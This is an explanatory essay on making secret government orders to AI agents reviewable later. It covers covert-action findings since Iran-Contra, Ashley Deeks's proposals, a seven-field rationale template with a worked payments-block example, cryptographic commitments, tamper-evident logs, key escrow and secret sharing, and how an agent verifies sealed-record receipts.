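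A Lebanese magazine exposed the sales in November 1986. It then emerged that National Security Council staff had used private companies to pass some of the profits to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. On 21 November John Poindexter, by then the national security adviser, tore up the signed finding of December 1985. He later testified that the document would have embarrassed Reagan because it made the operation look like a plain trade of arms for hostages. Investigators had to rely on a draft that survived at the CIA.

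### The law since 1991

Congress rewrote the rules in August 1991. The current version, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* in the U.S. Code, directly addresses most of these failures.

| Rule for covert actions | Failure that it addresses | Equivalent for a secret order |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is in writing. In an emergency, someone records the decision at once and turns it into a written finding within 48 hours | The oral approval that Reagan could not remember | The official seals a rationale first or, in an emergency, a one-line reason that the official completes within 48 hours |
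| A finding may not approve acts that have already occurred | The finding of December 1985 | A rationale sealed after the act does not count, except under the emergency rule |
| The finding names every agency that takes a significant part and states whether outsiders will | Operations by White House staff, Israel and private dealers | The rationale names the AI system, its operator and any bank or contractor involved |
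| The president reports the finding to Congress before the action starts, with exceptions | Almost ten months of silence about the January finding | The record names the reviewing body and the date on which it may open the record |

An official who takes the full 48 hours allowed to finish the rationale after the agent has acted may already know how the firm reacted, and can adjust the reasons accordingly. The scheme should therefore keep both the first short reason and the full version, so that a reviewer can compare them.

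The law allows wider exceptions to the notice requirement. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both chambers and of their intelligence committees, instead of the full committees. He must give written reasons for limiting access, and within 180 days either renew them or give all committee members access. He may also give no prior notice, provided that he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Congress left that phrase undefined, although Justice Department lawyers had argued in December 1986 that similar wording gave the president almost unlimited discretion. The committees cannot veto anything, because under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code the law may not be read as requiring their approval.

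A stronger legal control bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until a finding exists. An AI agent that waits for a sealed record before acting would apply the same condition to the action itself.

The finding is, however, a thin model for the content of a rationale. The president must determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and may not authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a statute. The law does not require a finding to list facts, their sources, milder alternatives, the expected harm or an end date.

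### Deeks on who reads secret reasons

In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks asks whether giving reasons does any good when the public cannot read them. She thinks public reasons are almost always better than secret ones, so she compares secret reasons with giving none.

Secret reasons have several kinds of reader. Superiors read them before signing, and subordinates read them to learn how to carry out the decision. Colleagues in other agencies may be the hardest to satisfy, since they know the facts and often have rival interests. Allied governments also see some of the reasons. Deeks adds two imagined audiences: later administrations, which will inherit the files, and the public, which may read them after a leak or declassification. A former CIA lawyer described applying a "Washington Post test" to planned operations, asking how Americans would view them if the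 newspaper found out.

She argues that public reasons improve decisions, help government run efficiently, hold officials to consistent positions, lend them legitimacy and make them accountable. She thinks all five benefits survive secrecy in a weaker form. The benefit to decisions survives best, because an official who must write a reason has to gather facts and think about options even if nobody reads the result. Her main experimental support is a paper by Edward Stiglitz, unpublished at the time, which found that people with a duty to others handled it differently when they had to give reasons. Secrecy weakens accountability most. For example, officials relied on Justice Department memos approving harsh interrogation until 2004, when a new head of the office that wrote the memos withdrew them and criticized their legal analysis as careless.

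Sealing a rationale would lose much of the benefit Deeks describes, because most of the readers in her account see the reasons while they can still object. Only the discipline of writing and the expectation of a later reader would remain. A modest remedy is to have one cleared person outside the official's chain of command read the rationale just before sealing and add a signed comment. This person could neither approve nor stop the order, but a written dissent would show the later reviewer where to look. The executive order on US intelligence provides a precedent, since it requires the National Security Council to send the president any dissents along with its recommendations on covert action.

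Deeks concedes several problems. Officials may treat giving reasons as a formality, recite phrases from a statute, or give a credible reason that is not their actual one. She calls the barest version "multiple choice", where an official who classifies a document can give only a section number, such as 1.4(b), as the reason. Agency lawyers sometimes agree that an operation is lawful but not on why, and settle on the simplest statement they can all accept. Writing takes time, bad reasons can become precedents, and assurances about careful internal debate may give the public false comfort. Officials who are confident that their reasons will stay hidden for years may also take less care over them.

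Deeks still concludes that the benefits far outweigh the costs. Her evidence is mostly documents that became public, which could be better reasoned than those still secret. She considers them fairly representative because officials often cannot predict which decisions will leak. That argument is plausible for a controversial war but less so for a routine order to a payments agent.

### Her proposal for high-risk AI

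Three years later, Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposed that Congress use the covert-action law as a model for AI. The president could not authorise a high-risk AI tool without first signing an "AI Determination". This document would:

- describe the tool briefly
- determine that its use is necessary to promote national security
- identify the agencies that may use it
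- assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law
- conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

The statute would cover tools that pose a significant risk to life, or whose exposure could foreseeably cause serious damage to diplomatic or military relations. Deeks's examples include systems that could start an armed conflict on their own and systems whose output leads directly to detention or prosecution. The president would notify certain committees soon after signing and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. As a lighter alternative, cabinet members could sign for their own agencies. Deeks expects that any version would lead the executive to set up a group of lawyers from several agencies to check the drafts, as it has for covert action.

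*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks recommended presidential sign-off again in a lecture that spring. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she suggests that if Congress cannot agree on such a statute, it should at least require reports on national security AI. The Institute for Law & AI would go further and require congressional approval before AI is deployed in certain high-risk areas.

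An AI Determination would cover a tool rather than each order, so it would leave the same gap as Gillibrand's bill. The payments agent might not qualify as high-risk, since blocking a transfer rarely threatens anyone's life.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) points out that notification rules are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock. Attaching the rationale to each secret order avoids much of this problem, because a human issues the order at a particular moment. The problem remains for standing instructions such as "block any firm that pays this port agent". One rationale would then cover hundreds of blocks, so it should justify the criterion and cap the number of firms that can be blocked.

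### The seven fields

A usable rationale must contain more than either the finding or the AI Determination does. The template below is a proposal, but several of its fields have precedents in US rules that Deeks collects.

1. **Facts relied on.** The official lists each fact separately, with names, dates and amounts, and includes known facts that point the other way. FBI agents already have to explain in detail what an investigation rests on before they demand records with a national security letter.
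2. **Source of each fact.** The official cites a file and its date, and notes how the source came to know. If an AI tool produced the fact, the entry names the tool and version and states what a person checked. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* points out that lawyers assessing the raid on Osama bin Laden would have had an even harder job if AI had detected and targeted him.
3. **Legal authority.** The official cites the exact power and matches each of its conditions to a listed fact.
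4. **Alternatives rejected.** The official names the milder measures and explains why each would fail in this case. President Obama's 2013 rules on lethal strikes similarly required planners to explain why action against anyone other than identified high-value targets was necessary.
5. **Expected harm.** The official states who will suffer, roughly how much, and how to undo it.
6. **End date.** The order lapses on a fixed day, and any extension needs a new rationale. FBI guidelines from 1989 likewise limited some preliminary inquiries to 90 days and required written reasons for each further 30.
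7. **What would show the order to be wrong.** The official names something observable and a date by which a reviewer can look for it.

The last field has no close precedent in the covert-action law. It addresses a weakness that Deeks takes from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people defending their opinions ignore counterarguments unless they expect to have to answer them. The field also gives the agency a reason to stop early. If the evidence turns up on day 4, the official should lift the block without waiting for a reviewer.

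The length of the rationale should depend on the stakes. One line per field is enough for an order to hold a container for 48 hours, but the rationale for the payments order should run a page or two.

### A weak and a strong rationale for the payments order

Both rationales in the table are invented, as are the files and the law they cite. The official issues the order on 3 March.

| Field | Weak rationale | Strong rationale |
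|---|---|---|
| Facts | The firm's activities threaten national security. | In February the firm paid 2.1 million in three transfers to a port agent that serves no ships. An informant reports that the money is for rifles and that the last instalment is due on 10 March. The firm's owner is a major donor to the opposition, and there is an election in May. |
| Sources | Reliable and sensitive intelligence. | Transfers: bank file 118, 24 February. Rifles: informant report 7, 26 February, from someone who saw the contract. Donations: public register. No AI tool contributed. |
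| Authority | The ministry's statutory powers. | Section 12 of the Payments Act, which allows a block on money for illegal arms. Informant report 7 supplies the evidence for that condition. |
| Alternatives | Officials considered less intrusive measures and found them inadequate. | Search the ship: it loads abroad. Ask a court for a freeze: the court would have to notify the firm, which could then identify the informant. Block only the port agent: the firm could pay through another within hours. |
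| Harm | Limited and proportionate. | 60 staff and about 40 suppliers. Wages go through. Late fees could reach 300,000, which the ministry can repay. |
| End date | As long as necessary, up to 30 days. | 13 March, unless a second authority renews the block. |
| Evidence against | None expected. | Invoices for real port services, or a cargo without rifles when the ship docks on 2 April. |

A reviewer reading the weak version can confirm little more than that an official signed it on a certain date. The same text could be used for any other firm, and an official trying to cut off a political donor could sign it without making up any facts.

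With the strong version, the reviewer can open bank file 118, check that it predates the order and compare the amounts. She can ask the port agent's other customers what it does, question the informant's handler and read the inspection report from 2 April. Deeks notes that US judges already review classified evidence in private when someone challenges an asset freeze. However, the targets of those freezes know about them and can sue.

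Specific claims make lying riskier. Suppose a reviewer can check five claims independently, and a false claim passes a check half the time while a true one passes 95% of the time. A rationale in which all five are false then passes every check about 3% of the time, while an honest one does so about 77% of the time. A rationale with no checkable claims always passes, whether it is honest or not, so the reviewer learns as little from it as the agent did from the bare order.

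By the same figures, almost a quarter of honest rationales would fail at least one check. A single error should therefore lead to questions, not a finding of abuse. The checks are also less independent than the calculation assumes, since one lying informant can make three facts wrong at once.

An accurate rationale can still hide a bad motive. Suppose an official searches the donor's accounts for anything odd, finds the three transfers, and writes them up accurately. The transfers would pass every check, so the reviewer would have to ask when the official first took an interest in the firm and whether other firms paid the same port agent without losing access to their money. This is why the strong rationale mentions the donations. Leaving out such an obvious fact is itself evidence of a bad motive.

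### Stock phrases, borrowed reasons and thin files

Reviewers can treat a stock phrase as if the field had been left blank. They should read an office's rationales side by side, because a phrase like "less intrusive measures were inadequate" may look reasonable in one rationale but becomes suspicious when it appears in dozens. Repetition should be expected only in the field that cites legal authority, since officials often use the same power.

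A lawyer who knows what reviewers look for can make a poor decision look careful, which is hard to detect, and the CIA's general counsel drafted the finding that ratified the missile shipment of November 1985. Lawyers should still write the legal field, under their own names, but the issuing official should vouch for the facts. Similarly, the Justice Department's 2009 policy on state secrets requires an agency that wants to keep evidence out of court to submit a detailed declaration based on personal knowledge.

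A language model can produce a specific and sober rationale for any order within seconds, so a well-written rationale is no longer evidence that anyone thought about the order. Deeks warns in the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) that AI explanations may be made up and still make sense to a human. She adds that Congress can question a Treasury secretary and keep asking if the answers seem unreasonable. The scheme should keep such questioning possible by requiring a named official who can defend the rationale in person without reading from it.

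Sealing the instructions and drafts along with the final text seems more practical than banning AI drafting, which would be hard to enforce and would also stop harmless help with wording. A reviewer could learn a great deal from a request to "justify blocking this firm" followed by six different justifications. The rationale should also cite, for each fact, a document that predates the drafting, since a model can invent an informant's report much more easily than an official can insert one into another agency's dated files.

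Some officials will respond to these requirements by writing less. They may discuss the real reasons by telephone and record only reasons that sound respectable. The two Iran findings suggest how this works. The one that Poindexter destroyed was frank about the hostages, while the one of January 1986 listed them after a more moderate government in Iran and better intelligence. An honest official may also hesitate to write that an ally's police are corrupt, in case the file leaks.

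A promise of long secrecy would encourage candour, but it could also encourage the carelessness that Deeks describes. The scheme can reduce this conflict by setting a short delay before review and a long one before disclosure, so that the official expects a strict reviewer with security clearance to read the rationale within weeks, but does not expect it to become public for years.

Officials who put too little in the rationale should also be at a disadvantage on review. US courts generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, a rule that goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (Supreme Court, 1943). A reviewer could likewise refuse to let the issuing official defend the payments order with facts they knew on 3 March but left out of the rationale. If the ship did turn out to carry rifles, the ministry would have been right about the firm, but an official who had sealed only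 the weak version of the rationale would still have failed to justify the order.

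## How to seal the record and who holds the keys

Once the official has written the reasons for blocking the shipping firm's payments, the ministry has to seal the record. Cryptography makes it practically impossible to alter a sealed record unnoticed. Keeping the record readable for a reviewer years later is harder, because that depends on the people who hold the copies and the keys.

### Fixing a text without showing it

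A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 string.

Publishing the hash of an order would commit the official to its wording but would not always keep it secret. Suppose the official hashes only a standard sentence that blocks firm X for N days from date D. With 50,000 firms, 90 possible durations and 365 dates, the sentence has about 1.6 billion possible versions. A good graphics card can hash all of them in a second or two and find the one that matches the published hash.

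A commitment prevents this by mixing in a random value. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, append 256 random bits to a text before hashing it with SHA-256. If *m* is the text and *r* the random value, the commitment is *c* = SHA-256(*m* followed by *r*). For the payments order, the steps would be as follows:

1. On 3 March the official finishes *m*, a file with the order and all seven fields of the rationale.
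2. The ministry's software draws *r*, which has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody can try them all.
3. The software computes *c*, a string that begins, say, 5e07.
4. The ministry sends *c* and the order number to a log outside its control, and keeps *m* and *r* secret.
5. In April a reviewer receives *m* and *r*, repeats the calculation and checks that the result is the string in the log.

If the official has meanwhile changed the date of the last instalment from 10 March to 12 March, the strings will not match.

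A commitment is *hiding* if someone who sees only *c* learns nothing useful about *m*, and *binding* if its maker cannot find a second text that also fits *c*. With SHA-256, a dishonest official would need about 2^128 attempts to find two texts that fit the same *c*, which is far beyond any computer.

The official could cheat more easily by sealing two rationales on 3 March, one about rifles and one about unpaid customs duties, and later opening whichever fits what inspectors find on the ship. Each commitment would be valid, so the log should accept only one per order number and treat any later version as an amendment that the reviewer reads alongside the original.

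### Timestamps and append-only logs

A commitment shows that a text has not changed, but not when the official made the commitment. To date it, a timestamping authority adds the current time to *c* and signs both. The signature proves that the text existed by then, though the official may have written it weeks earlier. Everyone must trust the authority, which could sign a false date as a favour.

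An append-only log reduces that trust. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who inserts or changes an old entry must also change every later one, and a court that recorded yesterday's last hash would see the mismatch. The log can also arrange its entries as a hash tree, so that a reviewer doesn't have to read the whole chain. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the log supplies the other hashes a reviewer needs to recompute the root. It supplies three for a tree of eight entries and 20 for a tree of a million.

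Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log of this kind for AI agents and attacked it at ten positions in a record of 10,000 invented events. The simple chain caught nine out of ten edits and deletions, missing only those at the end, where no later entry could expose the change. Adding a hash tree caught the rest. Neither could detect a fork, in which the keeper of the log shows one version to the AI system and another to the court, because each version is internally consistent. Publishing the tree's roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, exposed every fork.

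The protection takes little time and can cost little money. Recording an event took a median of about 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes. Publishing a root after every 100 events would cost a projected $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. The tests were small and used mostly synthetic data, but the underlying methods are old and well understood.

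A ministry may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think one is justified mainly when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. A state could instead print the root in its official gazette each evening, where nobody could replace it unnoticed. The time between published roots matters because an intruder who takes over the log at noon can still rewrite everything since the last one, and can add false entries afterwards.

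Their recorder stores what the agent proposed, which rules software checked, whether a human approved and what happened. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. The official's reasons, which a sealed rationale would contain, would have to be added as a separate document. A log of this kind also can't show that every order reached it, so that needs other checks.

### AUDIT and sealed surveillance orders

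The most detailed design for a comparable problem is AUDIT, which Frankle and colleagues developed for US surveillance orders under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. A police agency asks a federal judge for an order to obtain someone's data and, once the judge signs it, takes it to a company such as Google. The judge often seals the order and forbids the company to tell the customer.

Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget many of these orders, so temporary seals become permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. AUDIT replaces the cover sheet with a public append-only ledger.

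| Who posts | What they post | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires, with further details if the court wishes | Once the court releases the order, that it is the original |
| Agency | A commitment to its request for data and a zero-knowledge argument | That the request agrees with a judge's order |
| Company | A commitment to the data it handed over and a zero-knowledge argument | That the data agree with the order and the request |

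A judge must publish at least the expiry date. Without it, nobody outside the court would know when to ask for the document. A judge can still refuse to open the document, but has to refuse a specific request instead of forgetting about it. For the payments order, the equivalent is a review date.

A zero-knowledge argument convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. You would have about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers convince him that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. AUDIT uses a mathematical version that needs no conversation. The agency posts a short string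 that anyone can check later.

The prototype supported arguments for these statements:

- The person who posted a commitment knows the text and random value behind it, so it is not just a meaningless string.
- Two commitments contain the same text. For example, the agency can prove that the email address in its request is the one the judge approved, without showing the address.
- A commitment contains the same text as one of up to 1,000 others. This hides which judge approved the request, and when.

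Zero-knowledge arguments can in principle prove more complicated relations, such as one number being smaller than another. An official could then prove that the payments order lasts no more than ten days, or that the order the agent received is the one in the sealed record. But the official could not prove in this way that the port agent serves no ships, because these arguments only concern what documents contain, and a false document can satisfy them.

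AUDIT also lets courts compute joint statistics without showing each other their figures. Suppose a judge has issued 14 orders. Her computer splits 14 into 12 random-looking numbers that add up to it in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and sends one to each of the 12 regional appeals courts. Each appeals court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the 12 subtotals together give the national total. The judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one of the 12 courts' servers is uncompromised. The courts can also answer questions such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, though this takes several rounds of calculation.

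The measurements suggest that the computation would be manageable. Each argument took up 287 bytes, and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce and at most about a third of a second to check. For a national total covering 1,000 judges (the federal system has roughly 900), the appeals courts' part of the calculation took under 20 seconds. A calculation run directly among 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. However, the tests simulated all the courts on a single machine with random figures, so they did not cover slow connections, lost passwords or judges who were away.

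AUDIT also depends on courts that follow the rules. If an agency and a company collude, they can post nothing, and the designers hope that a judge will ask for the missing entries when the data turn up as evidence at a trial. A secret payment block has neither safeguard, because no judge approves it at the start and it may never lead to a trial. The bank or the operator of the AI agent could take the company's role and post its own commitment to the instruction it received.

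### Goldwasser and Park's scheme for secret law

AUDIT assumes that the rules are public even if the orders are secret, but in national security some of the rules are classified too. The payments ministry might have a secret directive that allows a block only when two independent sources confirm an arms deal, and publishing it would show arms dealers how careful they need to be.

Goldwasser and Park (2017) proposed a system in which an agency commits to its secret records and uses zero-knowledge arguments to show that they comply with rules that are also secret. Nobody can back-date an entry, and an agency that deletes a record remains accountable for the deletion. In one variant, agencies pay fees that depend on a record's contents, such as a fee for breaking a regulation, without revealing those contents. The scheme could run directly on Ethereum, or in a simpler form with weaker guarantees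 on Bitcoin.

A public commitment to the two-source directive would at least stop the ministry from loosening the directive after a block and claiming it had always read that way. The public still could not judge whether the directive was lawful or sensible. Someone cleared to read it would have to do that, and the zero-knowledge argument adds little for a person who can see both the directive and the record. Its main use is to reassure people who will never have clearance.

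Neither scheme appears to be in use. The AUDIT team was exploring a prototype with federal judges in August 2018, according to MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, but no court appears to have adopted one. Courts still have more basic needs. A 2026 Senate bill would require them to set up secure electronic filing for surveillance applications so that officers need not deliver them in person, according to a summary from Senator Wyden's office, *Section by Section Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026*. Courts whose systems are not secure enough could postpone this a year at a time.

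### Why a commitment may never open

A commitment fixes the text but does not store it. If the official loses either *m* or the random value *r*, no reviewer can confirm what the record contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if their recorder's stored contents disappear and nobody has another copy, the published hash proves only that a log existed. A commitment to the Iran-Contra finding that Poindexter tore up would have exposed any false replacement, but could not have recovered the original.

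The argument of knowledge in AUDIT proves that the official knows the text at the moment of sealing, but not that the ministry will keep it for five years. A court can order someone to open a commitment, but this won't help if the only copy of the text is gone. Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022), in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?*, conclude that the US privilege against self-incrimination would generally not prevent such an order, but that under their framework a court generally could not compel someone to create a commitment. Their analysis concerns individuals in criminal cases, so it offers little guidance on what a ministry must produce.

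A legal presumption could partly fill the gap by requiring the reviewer to treat an order as unjustified and compensate the firm if the ministry cannot open the record. This removes most of the benefit of deliberately losing a bad rationale, though an official may still prefer a finding of carelessness to proof of a crime. It also penalizes an honest official who loses a record by accident, such as in a server fire. Both problems are smaller if someone outside the ministry holds a copy.

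### Encrypted copies in escrow

The simplest way to keep a copy is escrow, meaning custody by parties other than the issuing official. The ministry encrypts the record and sends copies to, for example, the national archive and the audit office. It gives the key to someone else, so neither office can read what it stores. Each office checks that its copy has arrived and signs a receipt with the order number and the commitment. The AI agent can require these receipts before it blocks anything.

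The escrow cannot read the encrypted copy, so a dishonest official could deposit an unrelated text instead of the rationale. A reviewer who opened it would see that the text did not match the commitment, but by then the rationale may be gone. In principle, a zero-knowledge argument could show beforehand that the encrypted copy contains the committed text. However, AUDIT's tests used texts of up to 1,232 bytes, and a rationale of a page or two would be several times longer. A sealing device under the escrow's control may be more practical at present. It would receive the text, compute the commitment, encrypt the copy and erase its memory. The device would give spies one more machine to attack, but only for the few seconds when it holds readable text.

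Each record should have its own key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a batch key, which is itself derived from a master key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the others. Anyone who obtains a batch key can read the entire batch, so the records' security depends on protecting the batch and master keys.

### Splitting the key

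One person who holds a key can lose it, sell it or refuse to use it. Secret sharing divides the key among several custodians so that any group of a chosen size can restore it together. Under a three-of-five rule, software picks random numbers *a* and *b* to define a curve, *f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax* + *bx*², where *K* is the key, and gives custodian number *i* the value *f*(*i*). Any three custodians can work out the curve, and therefore *K*, from their values, but two can learn nothing about *K* because their values fit a curve for every possible key.

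In a toy example that uses remainders after division by 101, suppose *K* is 42, *a* is 7 and *b* is 3. The five custodians receive 52, 68, 90, 17 and 51. The first three can recover the key by computing 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. Other groups of three get the same answer with different multipliers. Real keys use numbers with dozens of digits.

Splitting a new key for every order would be tedious, and the custodians may be unavailable when an official needs to seal a record. Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues avoid both problems in *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, a design for lawful access to users' data. They split one secret key among a committee and encrypt every user's secret with the matching public key, so the committee is needed only when someone asks to open a secret. Its members check that the police have a valid warrant before they help, and each opening leaves a ledger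 entry for an auditor to examine. Fetzer and colleagues argue that earlier ledger schemes recorded surveillance but did not force anyone to leave a trace before gaining access.

Custodians of sealed rationales could adopt the same rule and help decrypt a record only after the reviewer has posted a signed request. The ministry would then find out if someone used the proper channel to open its records early. Fetzer and colleagues say their system is not yet efficient enough for practical use because the encrypted messages are too large. They tested the idea on a messaging service that keeps senders anonymous but lets the police identify them later, a feature a ministry's archive would not need. The committee's workload is less of a problem because it grows only with the number of people under surveillance, not the number of users.

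### How many custodians

The choice of rule depends on whether the designers worry more that nobody will be able to open the record or that someone will open it too early. Suppose each custodian independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a reviewer asks. Under a three-of-five rule, the reviewer can't open the record if at least three custodians are unavailable. The chance of exactly three being unavailable is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, and including four and five brings the total to about 0.9%. Under a five-of-five rule, a single absence prevents opening, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

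To estimate the risk of early opening, suppose each custodian independently has a 5% chance of being willing to collude. This figure is invented, and nobody has good data on the real one.

| Custodians needed | Reviewer cannot open the record | Custodians can collude to open it early |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.001% | 23% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 8% | 0.003% |
| Five of five | 41% | 0.00003% |
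| Five of nine | 0.09% | 0.003% |

Requiring all five custodians makes early opening almost impossible, but it also makes it likely that the reviewer can't open the record. A five-of-nine rule protects against early opening about as well as a four-of-five rule and is roughly 90 times less likely to leave the reviewer unable to open the record. However, it requires the state to find and clear nine trustworthy people and protect nine offices from burglary.

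Custodians can also collude to keep a record closed, and for secret orders to AI systems this is probably the greater danger. Suppose an official has blocked a political donor's payments and wants the record to stay sealed. Under five-of-five, the official needs only one custodian to refuse to open it. If each custodian has the same 5% chance of agreeing to refuse, the chance that at least one will is about 23%. Under three-of-five, the official needs three to refuse, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

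All these figures assume that the custodians act independently, which is unlikely if the same president appoints all of them. If there is a 2% chance that one faction gains control of every office, the risk that it opens or buries a record is at least 2% under any of the rules. Adding a sixth or seventh custodian from the same ministry reduces this risk less than choosing custodians whom different people appoint and can dismiss, such as a court, an audit office and a committee under an opposition chair. The custodians need not be the people who review the rationale.

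### Time-lock encryption

Time-lock encryption would let a record open at a set time without the custodians' cooperation. The classic method hides the key behind a long calculation, such as squaring a number trillions of times. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers would be hardly faster than one fast computer.

It is hard to predict how fast that computer will be. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle of this type that he expected to take 35 years. A Belgian programmer, Bernard Fabrot, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor, and a team with specialised hardware was about to finish after two months. A ministry that wanted to protect an informant for ten years could not rely on such an estimate. Somebody would also have to do the calculation for each order, which would be wasteful for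 thousands of orders.

A newer method uses a group of organisations that jointly publish a new value at regular intervals. Anyone can encrypt a text so that a particular future value will open it. This takes little computing, and the text can be opened on schedule. But it amounts to splitting a key among custodians who release it on a set date, because enough members of the group could together produce the value early. The record may also never open if the group dissolves before that date.

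Either method also opens the record to everyone who has a copy, including the arms dealer, and no judge can extend the seal even if the informant is still at risk. A sensible compromise is to time-lock a copy that only the reviewing body's key can decrypt. The reviewer could then read it on the set date even if the custodians refused, but outsiders still could not.

Cryptographers have also considered witness encryption, in which a document can be opened once a certain event has occurred, such as the publication of a warrant. Fetzer and colleagues report that no efficient construction exists, and that the stronger version needed by one earlier surveillance scheme may be impossible.

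### What a visible entry reveals

A public log entry can give away a secret order even if the sealed record's contents stay hidden. Suppose the log shows that the payments desk sealed a record at 9.14, and the firm's payments start to fail at 9.20. The firm can now rule out a fault at its bank. Frankle and colleagues describe a similar risk in a district with little crime, where a gang might change its behaviour if it learned that the local judge had approved any surveillance at all.

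They suggest publishing fewer details, letting a higher court post on behalf of its judges, or using a group signature, which proves that some judge in the region signed without revealing which one. The payments ministry could go further and publish only the root of its log each evening. An outsider would then see one 32-byte string a day, whether the ministry had sealed 4 records or 400. Cleared reviewers would have access to the individual entries.

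If the public should also see a count of orders, the ministry could release it quarterly, combined with other agencies' figures. A daily count would be risky, since a jump from 5 records to 60 might reveal a raid. Seal expiry dates should also be rounded to the end of a quarter, which prevents a firm from recognising its own ten-day block.

### Theft of the escrow

An escrow for secret orders would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, since it would gather in one place the reasons behind a government's most sensitive decisions, which in most ministries are scattered among many files. Storing the encrypted records in one place and the key shares in others would force a thief to break into several institutions. But governments know who the custodians are, and Fetzer and colleagues warn that custodians can be corrupted or their keys stolen. In their design, the system operator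 keeps part of each secret offline, so the custodians could not open it alone even if all of them were corrupt.

If the ministry held a required part of the key to a sealed rationale, it could block the review. An independent archive could hold that part instead, but this would add another custodian that could lose it.

The damage from a theft also depends on how many records one key opens. If the custodians share a single key for all records, a thief who obtains three of five shares can read everything. Using a new key each month would limit the loss to that month's records. The custodians can also refresh their shares regularly by adding a new random curve that passes through zero at *x* = 0. The key stays the same, but a share stolen in March cannot be combined with one stolen in June.

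The official can further reduce the damage from a theft by leaving identifying details out of the rationale. The strong rationale for the payments order cites "informant report 7" without naming the informant, so a thief would still need the intelligence agency's file to learn the name. A thief also could not rewrite the rationale undetected, because the altered text would not match the commitment in the public log.

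### Keys that must last for decades

Some records may have to stay secret for 25 years or more, and a spy who copies an encrypted file today can wait for better computers to decrypt it. A large quantum computer could break the older public-key methods still widely used to exchange keys. It would weaken 256-bit symmetric encryption and SHA-256 far less. The US standards agency NIST published its first replacement standards for public-key methods in August 2024. A new escrow should use these from the start, because encrypting a record again later would not protect copies that had already been stolen.

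Commitments can avoid this risk to secrecy. A Pedersen commitment has the form *c* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *m* is the text encoded as a number, *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *h* are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. For every possible text there is a value of *r* that would produce the same *c*, so even unlimited computing power cannot reveal which text the official chose. Frankle and colleagues recommend this property, called perfect hiding, for particularly sensitive uses, including national security. A long rationale would first go through a hash function to shorten it.

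No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. With perfect hiding, several texts fit *c*, so only the difficulty of calculating a second pair stops the official from switching texts, and a quantum computer might remove that difficulty. The ministry can deal with this by having the escrow timestamp the encrypted record again with a newer method every few years, before the old one fails. The encrypted copy in escrow should itself allow only one text, so that it would still contradict an official who learned to reopen the commitment with a different one.

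People and institutions are likely to fail before the cryptography does. Suppose five custodians each hold a share of the key, any three shares can open the record, and each custodian has a 2% chance per year of permanently losing their share through a reorganisation, a fire or a retirement without a handover. If nobody checks for 25 years, each share has about a 40% chance of being lost, and there is about a 31% chance that too few remain to open the record. If the custodians test their shares every year and replace any that are missing, the record becomes unreadable only if at least three are lost in the same year, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening over 25 years.

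## How the AI system checks for a record, and how missing orders are found

On 3 March the payments agent receives the order to block the shipping firm, along with the escrow's receipt for a sealed record of the official's rationale. Neither the agent nor the software around it may read the rationale, so they cannot tell whether it is true. They can check only that the official has committed to some rationale for this exact order and that a reviewer is scheduled to open it on a set date.

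### Checking the receipt

If a receipt listed only an order number and a commitment, an official could seal a reason for holding a container and attach the receipt to an order to block a payment. The agent could not detect this, because it cannot open the commitment to see which order it covers. The sealing device can prevent this by making a second commitment, to the terms of the order alone, which the escrow signs as part of the receipt. The official sends the random value for this commitment with the order, so the agent's software can recompute the commitment and check that it matches the one in the receipt.

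| Check | The payments order | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the escrow sign the receipt? | The national archive and the audit office signed it with keys that the software already knew | A signature from a key that the ministry created that morning |
| Is this the official who sealed the record? | The same official signed the order and may block payments | A colleague's receipt |
| Do the terms match? | Block this firm for ten days from 3 March, but let wages through | The same order for 30 days, or without the exception for wages |
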